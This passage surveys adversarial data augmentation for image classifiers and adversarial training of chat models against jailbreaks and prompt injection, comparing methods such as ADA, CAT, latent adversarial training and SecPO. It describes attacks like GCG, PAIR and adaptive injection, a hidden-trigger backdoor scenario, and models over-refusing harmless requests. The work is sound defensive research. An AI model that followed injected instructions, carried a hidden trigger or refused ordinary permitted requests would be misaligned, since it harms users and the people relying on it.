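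However, the final layer receives only the features, so changing an image affects the loss only if it changes them. A change in brightness that leaves the features alone incurs no penalty, but gradient ascent won't produce it because it doesn't raise the loss. The penalty on feature distance therefore permits large pixel changes but doesn't steer the search towards them. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, also doubted that this distance would mean much early in training, when the features are still poor.

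### What the new points do to training

Volpi and colleagues offer two interpretations of their method, both for large $\gamma$. The first concerns where the search ends. Let $z_0$ be the features of the original image, $u$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. The features of the new point are then close to

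$$z_0 + (\gamma I - H)^{-1} u$$

This is a regularised Newton step. Newton's method uses both slope and curvature to estimate where a peak lies, and $\gamma$ keeps the step from being too long. In the earlier one-number example, with loss $z^2/2$, $z_0 = 1$ and $\gamma = 3$, both $u$ and $H$ equal 1. The formula gives $1 + 1/2 = 1.5$, which is exactly the peak. A step of $u/\gamma$, which ignores curvature, would reach only about 1.33.

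The other interpretation concerns the weights. With cross-entropy, the $\|u\|_2^2/(2\gamma)$ that the penalised search adds to the loss for small moves has a simple form. If $w_j$ is the list of final-layer weights for class $j$ and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to that class, the addition is

$$\frac{1}{2\gamma}\Big\|w_y - \sum_j p_j w_j\Big\|_2^2$$

The sum averages the classes' weights in proportion to their predicted probabilities. Training pulls this average towards the weights of the true class, whereas weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. With two classes, the penalty is proportional to $(1-p_y)^2$, so it is 25 times smaller when the true label's predicted probability is 0.9 than when it is 0.5.

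Volpi and colleagues print the coefficient as $1/\gamma$, but it should be $1/(2\gamma)$ because their cost is half the squared distance. Their own proof derives the factor of one half, but the final statement omits it. The interpretation still holds, but one printed inequality is false. It gives $\|u\|_2^2/(\gamma + L)$ as a lower bound on the increase in loss. In the one-number example with $\gamma = 30$, this bound is 0.032, but the actual increase is 0.017.

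### Digits and street scenes

Volpi and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on four other collections: SVHN (house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds), SYN (computer-generated digits) and USPS (handwritten postcodes). With $\gamma = 1$, accuracy was:

| Test set | ERM | ADA, one round | ADA, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3% | 28.4% | 33.5% |
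| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| SYN | 40.6% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
| USPS | 78.9% | 77.8% | 76.8% |

The improvements are modest, and accuracy on USPS was lower than with ERM for all 44 combinations of $\gamma$ and number of rounds tested. The paper's explanation is that USPS closely resembles MNIST, so a search for hard points doesn't produce images like it. If so, accuracy on MNIST itself may have fallen too. Another NIPS reviewer complained that the paper gave no results for MNIST.

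Changing $\gamma$ hardly affected accuracy. For values between $10^{-6}$ and $10^4$, SVHN accuracy after four rounds stayed between 30.4% and 34.6%, with no clear trend. This is convenient, because nobody can tune $\gamma$ on a domain they have never seen. But in theory $\gamma$ controls how far the points move, so changing it by a factor of ten billion should have a visible effect. Perhaps gradient ascent was not reaching the maximum. With a fixed step size, it can overshoot when $\gamma$ is large and stop far short when $\gamma$ is small.

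The second experiment used simulated street scenes, in which the network had to label every pixel as road, car, building and so on. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, divided by their combined area and averaged over classes. Each network trained on 900 images from one place in one condition, and then faced two other places in five conditions. The averages over those ten tests include:

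| Training images | ERM | ADA |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, dawn | 16.3 | 22.4 |
| Highway, night | 13.1 | 21.8 |
| Highway, spring | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| New York-like city, dawn | 19.3 | 23.1 |
| New York-like city, night | 18.7 | 22.2 |
| New York-like city, spring | 20.2 | 17.9 |

Adversarial augmentation gave the largest gain over ERM when the training images were highway scenes at night. Volpi and colleagues report that the improvement was statistically significant in every comparison with night-time training images, probably because ERM had overfitted to dark scenes. With city scenes in spring, the method did worse than ERM. All the scores were low, so even the improved networks labelled unfamiliar streets badly.

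### Searching for undecided predictions

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, thought that ADA's points stayed too close to the training data. Their method, ME-ADA, adds one term to the search:

$$\max_x \left[\text{loss}(\theta, x, y) + \beta\, h(x) - \gamma\, c(x, x_0)\right], \quad h(x) = -\sum_j p_j(x)\log p_j(x)$$

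Here $h$ is the entropy of the prediction. It is zero when the model gives one class all the probability and $\log 10 = 2.30$ when it gives ten classes equal probability. Suppose the model gives the true label a probability of 0.1 on each of two altered images. On the first, it gives the remaining 0.9 to a single wrong class, and on the second, it spreads the 0.9 evenly over the nine wrong classes. The loss is 2.30 in both cases, but the entropies are 0.33 and 2.30. Zhao and colleagues set $\beta = 10$ for digits, so the entropy term gives the evenly spread prediction an advantage of almost 20, far more than the loss usually varies.

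On the digit task, averaged over ten runs, accuracy was:

| Test set | ERM | ADA | ME-ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 31.95% | 35.70% | 42.00% |
| MNIST-M | 55.96% | 58.65% | 63.98% |
| SYN | 43.85% | 47.18% | 49.80% |
| USPS | 79.92% | 80.40% | 79.10% |

In this rerun, ADA made no meaningful gain on USPS, but it did not lose accuracy there either, so the earlier loss may depend on details of training.

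ME-ADA also helped on CIFAR-10 images corrupted in 15 ways, including noise, blur and fog. Average accuracy over four networks was 71.0% with ordinary training, 72.8% with adversarial training, 75.1% with ADA and 80.5% with ME-ADA. The gains were largest for three kinds of noise and for glass blur, at about 25 points, but accuracy fell slightly for fog, brightness and contrast. The method therefore seems to prepare a network better for damage to fine detail than for a change in a picture's overall look, such as the change from a photograph to a painting.

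The theoretical argument for the entropy term has a gap, so the case for the term rests on the experiments. Zhao and colleagues wanted images whose features carry a lot of information about the input, reasoning that the network has compressed such images poorly. They bound this information from below by the entropy of the predicted labels over the whole dataset, assuming that each image fully determines its predicted label. But their method raises the average entropy of the individual predictions. That average is zero under their assumption, and without the assumption it must be subtracted from the dataset-wide entropy to get the bound.

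### Searching only among realistic changes

An alternative is to restrict the search to changes that could happen in the real world. Luo, Mobahi and Bengio (2020) argue in *Data Augmentation via Structured Adversarial Perturbations* that raw adversarial changes make poor augmentation because they look like noise and seldom occur naturally, so a model wastes capacity learning to handle them. Their method turns the input gradient into a smooth warp or a recolouring.

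For the warp, suppose brightness increases by 0.2 per pixel from left to right, and the loss rises by 0.5 per unit of brightness at some pixel. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right lowers the brightness there by 0.2 and the loss by 0.1, so the picture should move left at that point to raise the loss. The program makes this calculation for every pixel, then smooths the result so that neighbouring pixels move together. The smoothing matrix depends only on the size of the image, so the program computes it once and needs just one gradient per image. Sampling warps at random would be far less effective, because a warp has two free numbers per pixel.

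The recolouring penalises changes in contrast between neighbouring pixels, which preserves outlines. In one example, it cut a network's confidence that a picture showed a cow from 87% to 61%. Luo and colleagues report that training on both kinds of altered image improved generalisation.

*AdvST* (2023) searches a much smaller space by running gradient ascent on the settings of standard edits, such as rotations and contrast changes, with a penalty on feature distance. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps this kind of search but lowers the learning rate in the outer step whenever small differences in the weights start to grow faster.

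Gradient ascent can also search over descriptions of scenes. *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (Agarwal and Chinchali, 2022) studies robots that look at an image, predict a path and follow it. A generative model draws the image from a short list of numbers, and every stage from those numbers to the final cost of the robot's movements is differentiable. Gradient ascent can therefore find scenes that make the robot move badly, while a penalty keeps the numbers close to those of a real scene. Image changes that fool the vision system but barely affect the path have little influence on the search. The tasks included moving objects with a robot arm and steering an aircraft along a runway. Retraining on these scenes improved control in unseen conditions by up to 36.2% compared with standard augmentation.

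The newest generators draw on far more than the training data. *PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) searches for hard examples among the pictures a text-to-image model can generate. In each round, it freezes the classifier and adjusts a small set of extra weights in the generator so that its pictures of each class get a high classification loss. It then trains the classifier on the original data plus that round's pictures. Unlike ADA, it drops the pictures from earlier rounds. An earlier version, *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026), looked for new styles without taking into account which ones were difficult for the classifier.

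Xu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on the standard benchmarks. But a model trained on a huge collection of captioned images has almost certainly seen sketches and cartoons, and part of any gain may come from that exposure. The test domains would then be new to the classifier but not to the model trained on captioned images.

### Is the search better than random augmentation?

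The obvious rival is RandAugment, which applies standard edits at random and needs no gradients. Heidari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, compare it with the adversarial methods on the digit task and on DomainNet, a collection with 345 classes and six visual styles, where the training images are photographs. BiSDG is their own method:

| Method | Digits | DomainNet |
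|---|---|---|
| ADA | 54.6% | 24.3% |
| ME-ADA | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| RandAugment | 66.4% | 26.3% |
| AdvST | 80.1% | 27.1% |
| BiSDG | 82.7% | 28.3% |

RandAugment beats both methods that search over pixels. AdvST beats RandAugment, by a wide margin on digits and a small one on DomainNet.

Results on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, are much less consistent. Four papers report the average accuracy on the other three styles after training on photographs. Two of them are Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, and Cho, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *PEER pressure*:

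| Source | Network | ADA | RandAugment | AdvST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidari and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 37.8% | 44.6% | 64.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 52.4% | – | 62.5% |
| Cho and Chunara | AlexNet | 50.9% | 49.5% | – |
| Cho and colleagues | AlexNet | 50.9% | 55.6% | 49.9% |

ADA's score differs by almost 15 points between two papers that use the same architecture, and RandAugment's differs by six points between two papers that share an author. Both gaps are larger than ADA's lead or deficit against RandAugment in the two AlexNet comparisons, so the PACS results don't show which method is better. AdvST does well on ResNet-18 but scores below random augmentation on AlexNet.

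A simple fix also improves random augmentation a great deal. Cho and Chunara argue that different edits of the same image can push the weights in opposite directions, so the network forgets one while learning the next. When they trained a network on MNIST digits at one angle and then retrained it on digits turned by a further 90 degrees, accuracy at the first angle fell to 25%. To reduce this forgetting, they take the 80% of weights that have changed most and average them with their earlier values. This raised RandAugment from 71.8% to 78.9% on digits and from 49.5% to 58.4% on PACS. Cho and colleagues average weights in a different way and reach 81.1% on digits, slightly above AdvST. ADA's growing dataset may help partly by reducing forgetting too, since the network keeps training on older points.

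Adversarial and random augmentation can both do worse than ordinary training (ERM). On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, Cho and colleagues report 76.9% for ERM, 73.4% for M-ADA (a descendant of ADA) and 72.4% for plain RandAugment. Random augmentation with their averaging reached 79.1%. They also found that accuracy on unseen domains fluctuates during training, which is a serious problem when there is no data from those domains for choosing a checkpoint. Averaging reduced the fluctuations.

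The clearest evidence that the search itself helps comes from an ablation of BiSDG by Heidari and colleagues. BiSDG imitates new domains with five fixed groups of edits and, much like TRADES, penalises the change in prediction at the worst point within a small distance of each image. Removing that penalty lowered accuracy on digits from 82.7% to 79.2%. ERM scores 49.3% on this task, so most of the improvement remained without the search. The edits were probably responsible for much of that improvement. They include inverted colours and altered lighting, which are plausible differences between collections of digits.

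Several recent methods skip the search for worst-case examples. *Pseudo Multi-Source Domain Generalization* (2025) says that adversarial generation can be unstable and computationally demanding, and instead treats each ordinary augmentation as a separate domain. For street scenes, *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) repaints each simulated image in several styles drawn at random from a pool of 10,000, then mixes 80% repainted images with 20% originals.

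### When does a new point still deserve its label?

In adversarial training, the limit on pixel changes helps ensure that a cat still looks like a cat. ADA has no such limit, yet it gives the new picture the old label, whatever the picture shows. The feature distance is a weak safeguard because the network being trained computes it. If the features don't yet separate a 3 from an 8, the search can turn one into the other while barely changing the features. An imperceptible change to the picture can also move the features a long way, producing a point that deserves its label but gives the network no information about a new domain.

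ME-ADA makes this harder because it favors pictures with uncertain, high-entropy predictions. Entropy can be equally high when a picture's style is unfamiliar, which makes the picture useful for training, and when the picture is ambiguous, which makes its label arbitrary.

Realistic edits are easier to justify, but which ones are suitable depends on the task. A cup turned upside down in a photograph is still a cup, but a 6 becomes a 9. Recolouring does no harm when a model is learning to recognise cows, but it makes lemons and limes very hard to tell apart. Agarwal and Chinchali keep the original path as the label if the search has changed only the weather or the background, since that path is still correct. If the scene has changed so much that the robot should take another route, a separate planning program can supply a new label.

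Xu and colleagues warn that an unconstrained search over a text-to-image model raises the loss by producing pictures that no longer match their class or are full of artefacts. To limit this, they generate varied reference pictures for each class and require the adjusted generator to remain good at removing noise from them. This constrains the generator as a whole but doesn't check individual pictures, so some may still have the wrong label.

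A wrong label does more harm in ADA than in adversarial training, because ADA keeps the mislabeled image until training ends and can use it as the starting point for new images in later rounds. People could label a sample of the new images without seeing the originals, as Bartoldson's team did with attacked CIFAR-10 images. The share of their labels that differ from the copied ones would show how far the search can go before the copied labels become wrong.

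## How is the search done in language models?

Every search described so far relies on changing an input slightly, such as by making a pixel a little brighter. Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gradient ascent can't change a token slightly, because there is nothing between two tokens for it to step to.

A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers, and computes everything else from those numbers. Backpropagation can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, and gradient ascent can follow it. The point it reaches generally isn't any token's embedding, so it can't be written as text. Rounding to the nearest token doesn't help much. For example, if two tokens have embeddings of equal length at right angles, the embeddings are about 1.41 times that length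 apart, so a shift of a tenth of that length rounds back to the original token.

Some researchers search over real tokens, trying substitutions and keeping the best. This is slow, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{90}$ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt. Others run gradient ascent on the embeddings, or on the activations of later layers, and train on points that don't correspond to any text. They hope that a model that resists those points will also resist adversarial text.

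### Perturbed embeddings and ordinary accuracy

Miyato and colleagues perturbed embeddings in 2017 to improve text classifiers that had few labelled examples. One of their methods, virtual adversarial training, finds the small change to the embeddings that most alters the model's prediction and penalises the difference. This penalty needs no label, like the gap term in TRADES. They also normalised the embeddings, because otherwise training could reduce the effect of a fixed-size perturbation by making the embeddings larger.

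Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, applied gradient ascent to larger pretrained models. They avoided real word substitutions because a word's meaning depends on its context, so without human checks it is unclear whether a sentence with a swapped word still deserves its label. Each weight update works like this:

```
delta = small random change to the embeddings
G = 0
repeat K times:
    run one forward and one backward pass on loss(embeddings + delta, y)
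    G = G + (weight gradient) / K
    delta = delta + alpha * (input gradient) / (its length)
    if delta is longer than eps, scale it back to eps
move the weights downhill, using G
```

Free adversarial training changes the weights after every pass, so its ascent steps always use a slightly outdated gradient. FreeLB changes them once every K passes, using the average gradient over the K points. It takes no less computation than PGD training, but it trains on K altered versions of each sentence instead of one. When fine-tuning uses dropout, Zhu and colleagues keep the same units switched off for all K passes, because otherwise each ascent step would increase the loss of a different network.

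On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the scores of two older models, BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. The gains were larger where training data was scarce. RoBERTa-large improved from 67.6 to 71.1 on CoLA, which has 8,500 training examples, but only from 90.2 to 90.6 on MNLI, which has 393,000. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' suggestion that altered points act as a regulariser and help most when a model is overfitting.

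### The objective for a chat model

Later work has mostly aimed at jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to give help it was trained to refuse. The training data consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $\hat y$ and a safe reply $y$. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, search for the change that makes the harmful reply most likely:

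$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} \; \log p_\theta\left(\hat y \mid E(x) + \delta\right)$$

Here $E(x)$ is the list of the prompt's embeddings, and $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th one. The outer step then minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta^*) \;+\; \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta^*) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

The first term makes the safe reply more likely given the altered prompt, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third uses an ordinary request $x'$ with a good answer $y'$ to keep the model useful. Without it, a model could do very well on the first two terms by refusing every request.

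In a two-class problem, making the wrong answer more likely is the same as making the right one less likely. But a chat model has many possible replies, so a search that only makes the safe reply less likely may end at a prompt that produces gibberish. The search therefore tries to make a specific harmful reply more likely.

The second term has no lower limit. Reducing the probability of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the loss by 6.9 but hardly makes the model safer. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cutoffs beyond which the gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its size. They call the method continuous adversarial training, or CAT.

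Their second method, CAPO, does without the ordinary requests. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, $p_0$:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(\hat y \mid x)}$$

The loss is $(h - 1/(2\beta))^2$, so the preference for the safe reply should grow by a set amount and then stop. (The published formula has a stray minus sign, which would push $h$ away from its target.) The frozen copy receives the original prompt. Training with a closely related loss became unstable when the copy received the altered prompt instead.

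### Embedding search against token search

Early attempts at adversarial training for chat models achieved little. The first success was R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024. R2D2 uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that appends tokens to the prompt. GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacements for these tokens, runs the model on each candidate and keeps the best.

Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes per training example for R2D2, compared with ten of each for ten steps of gradient ascent on the embeddings. Over a whole training run, CAPO used about 300 times fewer passes than R2D2.

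CAT's search takes less compute than R2D2's, and it also gave a more robust model in the paper's main comparison. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request, succeeded 40% of the time against a version of Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against one trained with CAT. Fine-tuning a small Gemma model with the CAPO loss but no search made it no more robust, so the robustness came from training on the altered embeddings. Using one ascent step instead of ten gave about the same robustness but made the model slightly less useful.

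They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. That would make embedding attacks a convenient substitute for slow token attacks like GCG, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was computed from only four models.

The R2D2 model learned to refuse commands, even harmless ones, because the harmful requests in its training were mostly phrased that way. It refused requests for both stories and bomb instructions when they began with "Tell me", and answered both when they began with "Could you please". Standard knowledge tests didn't reveal this serious fault because, unlike safety tests, they leave out the chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Xhonneux and colleagues added a test of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, and CAT and CAPO refused far fewer of them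 than R2D2 did.

### Searching in the hidden layers

The search can also run over activations inside the network. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed this for models that behave well in training and badly elsewhere. A model might misbehave only when its input contains the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. No search over inputs would find that trigger, but the trigger must change some activations inside the model, and a search over activations could make that change directly.

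A search over activations needs limits, because a large enough change to the last layer's activations can force any output. Jermyn suggested excluding the last few layers, limiting the size of each change, and changing only perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer.

Casper and colleagues first tried the method on language models with a search that only raised the loss on the desired reply. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead search for perturbations that make a specific harmful reply more likely. They perturb four evenly spaced layers and limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation at each layer separately. They alter activations only at the prompt's positions, which largely prevents the search from directly setting the activations that produce the harmful reply. Training with the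 untargeted search worked about as well as training with the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

On Llama-3-8B, they compared ordinary refusal training with refusal training that searched both the embeddings and the hidden layers. The attack success rates were:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With both searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
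| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many example dialogues | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The table doesn't show the effect of each search separately. On the older Llama-2-7B, adding the hidden-layer search to the embedding search gave the best average robustness. On that model, training took nine times as many passes as refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak their Llama-3 model by hand.

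Latent adversarial training has since become a common baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) runs it with 16 PGD steps on the embeddings and three hidden layers. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness.

### Why would moving embeddings protect against text?

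In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) give the first proof that training on perturbed embeddings can protect against perturbed inputs, though for a much simpler model than an LLM. The prompt contains $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem and one unsolved query. A transformer with linear attention multiplies each example by an embedding matrix $W$ and predicts the answer to the query. Training perturbs the embeddings by up to $\epsilon$, while the attacker at test time perturbs the raw inputs of the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$.

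The basic connection is easy to see. If an input moves by $d$, its embedding moves by $Wd$, whose length is at most $\sigma_{\max}\|d\|$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $W$, the most it can stretch any vector. A model that resists every embedding change up to $\epsilon$ therefore resists every input change up to $\epsilon/\sigma_{\max}$. Fu and Wang bound the expected loss under the input attack by

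$$C_1\,\frac{\left(1 + M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4} + C_2$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$. For a given $W$, a larger $\epsilon$ in training makes the first term smaller.

The proof replaces the training loss with an upper bound that is easier to minimise. The second term, $C_2$, doesn't shrink either. The trained model's prediction contains the inverse of a matrix with a multiple of $\epsilon^2$ added along its diagonal, as in ridge regression. With $W$ fixed, the prediction shrinks to zero as $\epsilon$ grows, whatever the prompt contains. The bound doesn't rule out a model that always predicts zero, which is immune to attack but useless, much like a chat model that refuses everything.

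The theorem also assumes an attacker who makes continuous changes, which leaves a gap between it and real attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length, so a typical perturbation set contains no token other than the original. GCG also adds new tokens, which is not a small change to any existing embedding. Protection against such attacks has to come from the model generalising, which the theorem doesn't cover.

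The sum in the bound grows with the largest singular values, and the denominator shrinks with the smallest. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the variance of the singular values to CAT. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model:

| Model | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, CAT with penalty | GCG success, CAT | GCG success, CAT with penalty |
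|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% | 18.0% | 16.0% |

The penalty made Vicuna much more useful and Mistral somewhat more useful, but it made Llama-3.1 less useful. These changes may not be due to the penalty, because the runs with it gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for plain CAT, and a lower weight could by itself make a model more useful and less robust. Changing the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1 made little difference. The damage from CAT itself is clearer, since it lowered the win rate of all six models, in Mistral's case from 91% to 16%.

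### Hard examples and cheaper updates

CAT and CAPO average the loss over all harmful requests, so a few that remain easy to exploit count for little. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give those requests more weight. Their method, WARDEN, is a form of distributionally robust optimisation that measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it reweights existing examples and leaves the search for altered embeddings as it was. The average over the batch becomes

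$$\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/\tau}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th altered example. In the gradient, each example has a weight proportional to $e^{L_i/\tau}$. Suppose three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3. At $\tau = 10$ the fourth gets 29% of the weight, close to an equal share, but at $\tau = 1$ it gets 71%. WARDEN either learns $\tau$ along with the weights or recalculates the best value for each batch.

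With recalculation, WARDEN reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack on a CAPO-trained Mistral-7B from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model still answered 95% of harmless requests. On Zephyr-7B, the same change reduced the attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. With a learned $\tau$ and CAT on Llama-3-8B, no attack succeeded, but the model answered 65% of harmless requests, down from 100%.

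The strongest starting point for WARDEN was MixAT, a 2025 method by Dékány and colleagues that combines embedding perturbations with attacks made of real text. On Zephyr-7B, the average attack success rate was 1.25% against the model trained with MixAT alone and 5% against the published CAT model. Both models answered 97.5% of harmless requests.

Other work makes the training more efficient. Xhonneux and colleagues already trained only small low-rank additions to the weights. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) freezes the model and trains a low-rank correction to its hidden activations. The correction covers a window of tokens at the end of the prompt, because correcting only the last token gave poor protection, as attention carries the attack in from earlier positions. The search runs on a copy of the model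 that leaves out the quarter of feed-forward neurons with the least influence on the loss. Together, the two changes cut the computation per training step by 29.6% and left 0.0118% of the parameters to train. They also reduced robustness somewhat, and were tested only on classifiers.

### When continuous search did not help

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is about prompt injection, where the user is honest but an email or web page that the model reads contains an attacker's instructions. A standard defence trains the model on documents with fixed injected texts, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that makes the model prefer answering the user over following the injection.

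They tested whether a search over embeddings would improve this defence on Llama-3.1-8B. For each example, they inserted ten extra embeddings, initialised from common words such as "the" and "and", and ran five or ten gradient steps to make the model follow the injection. They then updated the weights with DPO. The six configurations differed in the number of steps and in where the extra embeddings went:

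| Training examples | Attack success | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Random positions, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Random positions, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| End of the injection, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
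| End of the injection, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

None of the six did better than fixed text against these attacks. More search steps made the model more robust at every position, but its knowledge and mathematics got worse.

Chen and colleagues then searched over text without using gradients. One language model proposes injections, a second scores how well they work on the model in training, and the search keeps the best of 240 attempts for each example. Training the 8-billion-parameter model this way took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 GPUs. They also changed the DPO loss, which keeps the model close to a frozen, undefended copy. In DPO, that copy is given the injected document and is easily misled by it. Their version, SecPO, gives the copy the clean document instead, much as CAPO gives its frozen copy the original prompt.

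They tested these models with adaptive attacks, which keep revising an injection in response to the model's answers. Two of the attacks, Genetic and TAP, make up to 800 attempts per example. The third trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning:

| Training | Genetic | TAP | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Searched text, DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
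| Searched text, SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

Average scores on six ordinary benchmarks hardly changed. The injections found by searching against one model were also useful for training a second, without any new search. The Genetic attack succeeded 13.3% of the time against a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these stored injections with SecPO, compared with 93.7% after training on fixed text. This transfer is notable because worst-case points for image classifiers stop being the worst case as the weights change.

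### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict comes from the tests. The model trained on fixed text scored 1.8% in the embedding experiment, which used six fixed templates that resemble its training data, but the same model failed 85–95% of the time under adaptive attack. Chen and colleagues report no adaptive attacks on the six models trained with embedding search, so those models could do better or worse than the baseline under such attacks. The loss of general ability at ten steps is harder to attribute to the tests.

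The jailbreak results are imprecise because they come from few test requests. Xhonneux and colleagues and the WARDEN study both used 40 harmful requests, so each request changes the measured success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and a model that resists all 40 could still have a true failure rate of about 9%. Results also vary between training runs. The WARDEN study includes two versions of Llama-3-8B trained with CAT, one published and one retrained from public code. GCG succeeded against them 2.5% and 22.5% of the time, a larger difference than most of the improvements the study reports.

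Refusals make these numbers even harder to compare. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score on a jailbreak test, and multiple-choice knowledge tests may not show the damage. In the WARDEN study, the retrained CAT version of Mistral-7B answered every harmless request and lost less than a point on MMLU, while the version Fu and Wang trained lost most of its win rate. The two studies used different settings and slightly different versions of Mistral, but judging whole answers can also reveal damage that counting refusals misses.

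Resisting jailbreaks and resisting prompt injections probably also require different skills. A jailbreak asks for something harmful, so a model can resist it by recognising the subject, however the request is worded. An injected instruction can be harmless, such as a request for an anagram of "fire", and the model should ignore it only because it came from a document rather than the user. Small shifts in the embeddings of a harmful request produce many variations on the same subject, which suits training against jailbreaks but may do little to teach a model whose instructions to follow.

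The searches also differed. CAT moves the embeddings of existing words within a small radius. Chen and colleagues added new embeddings with no limit on their size and trained with the DPO loss, which they later found limited robustness. They didn't try embedding search with the SecPO loss, so their six failures are stronger evidence against combining their search with DPO than against continuous search in general.
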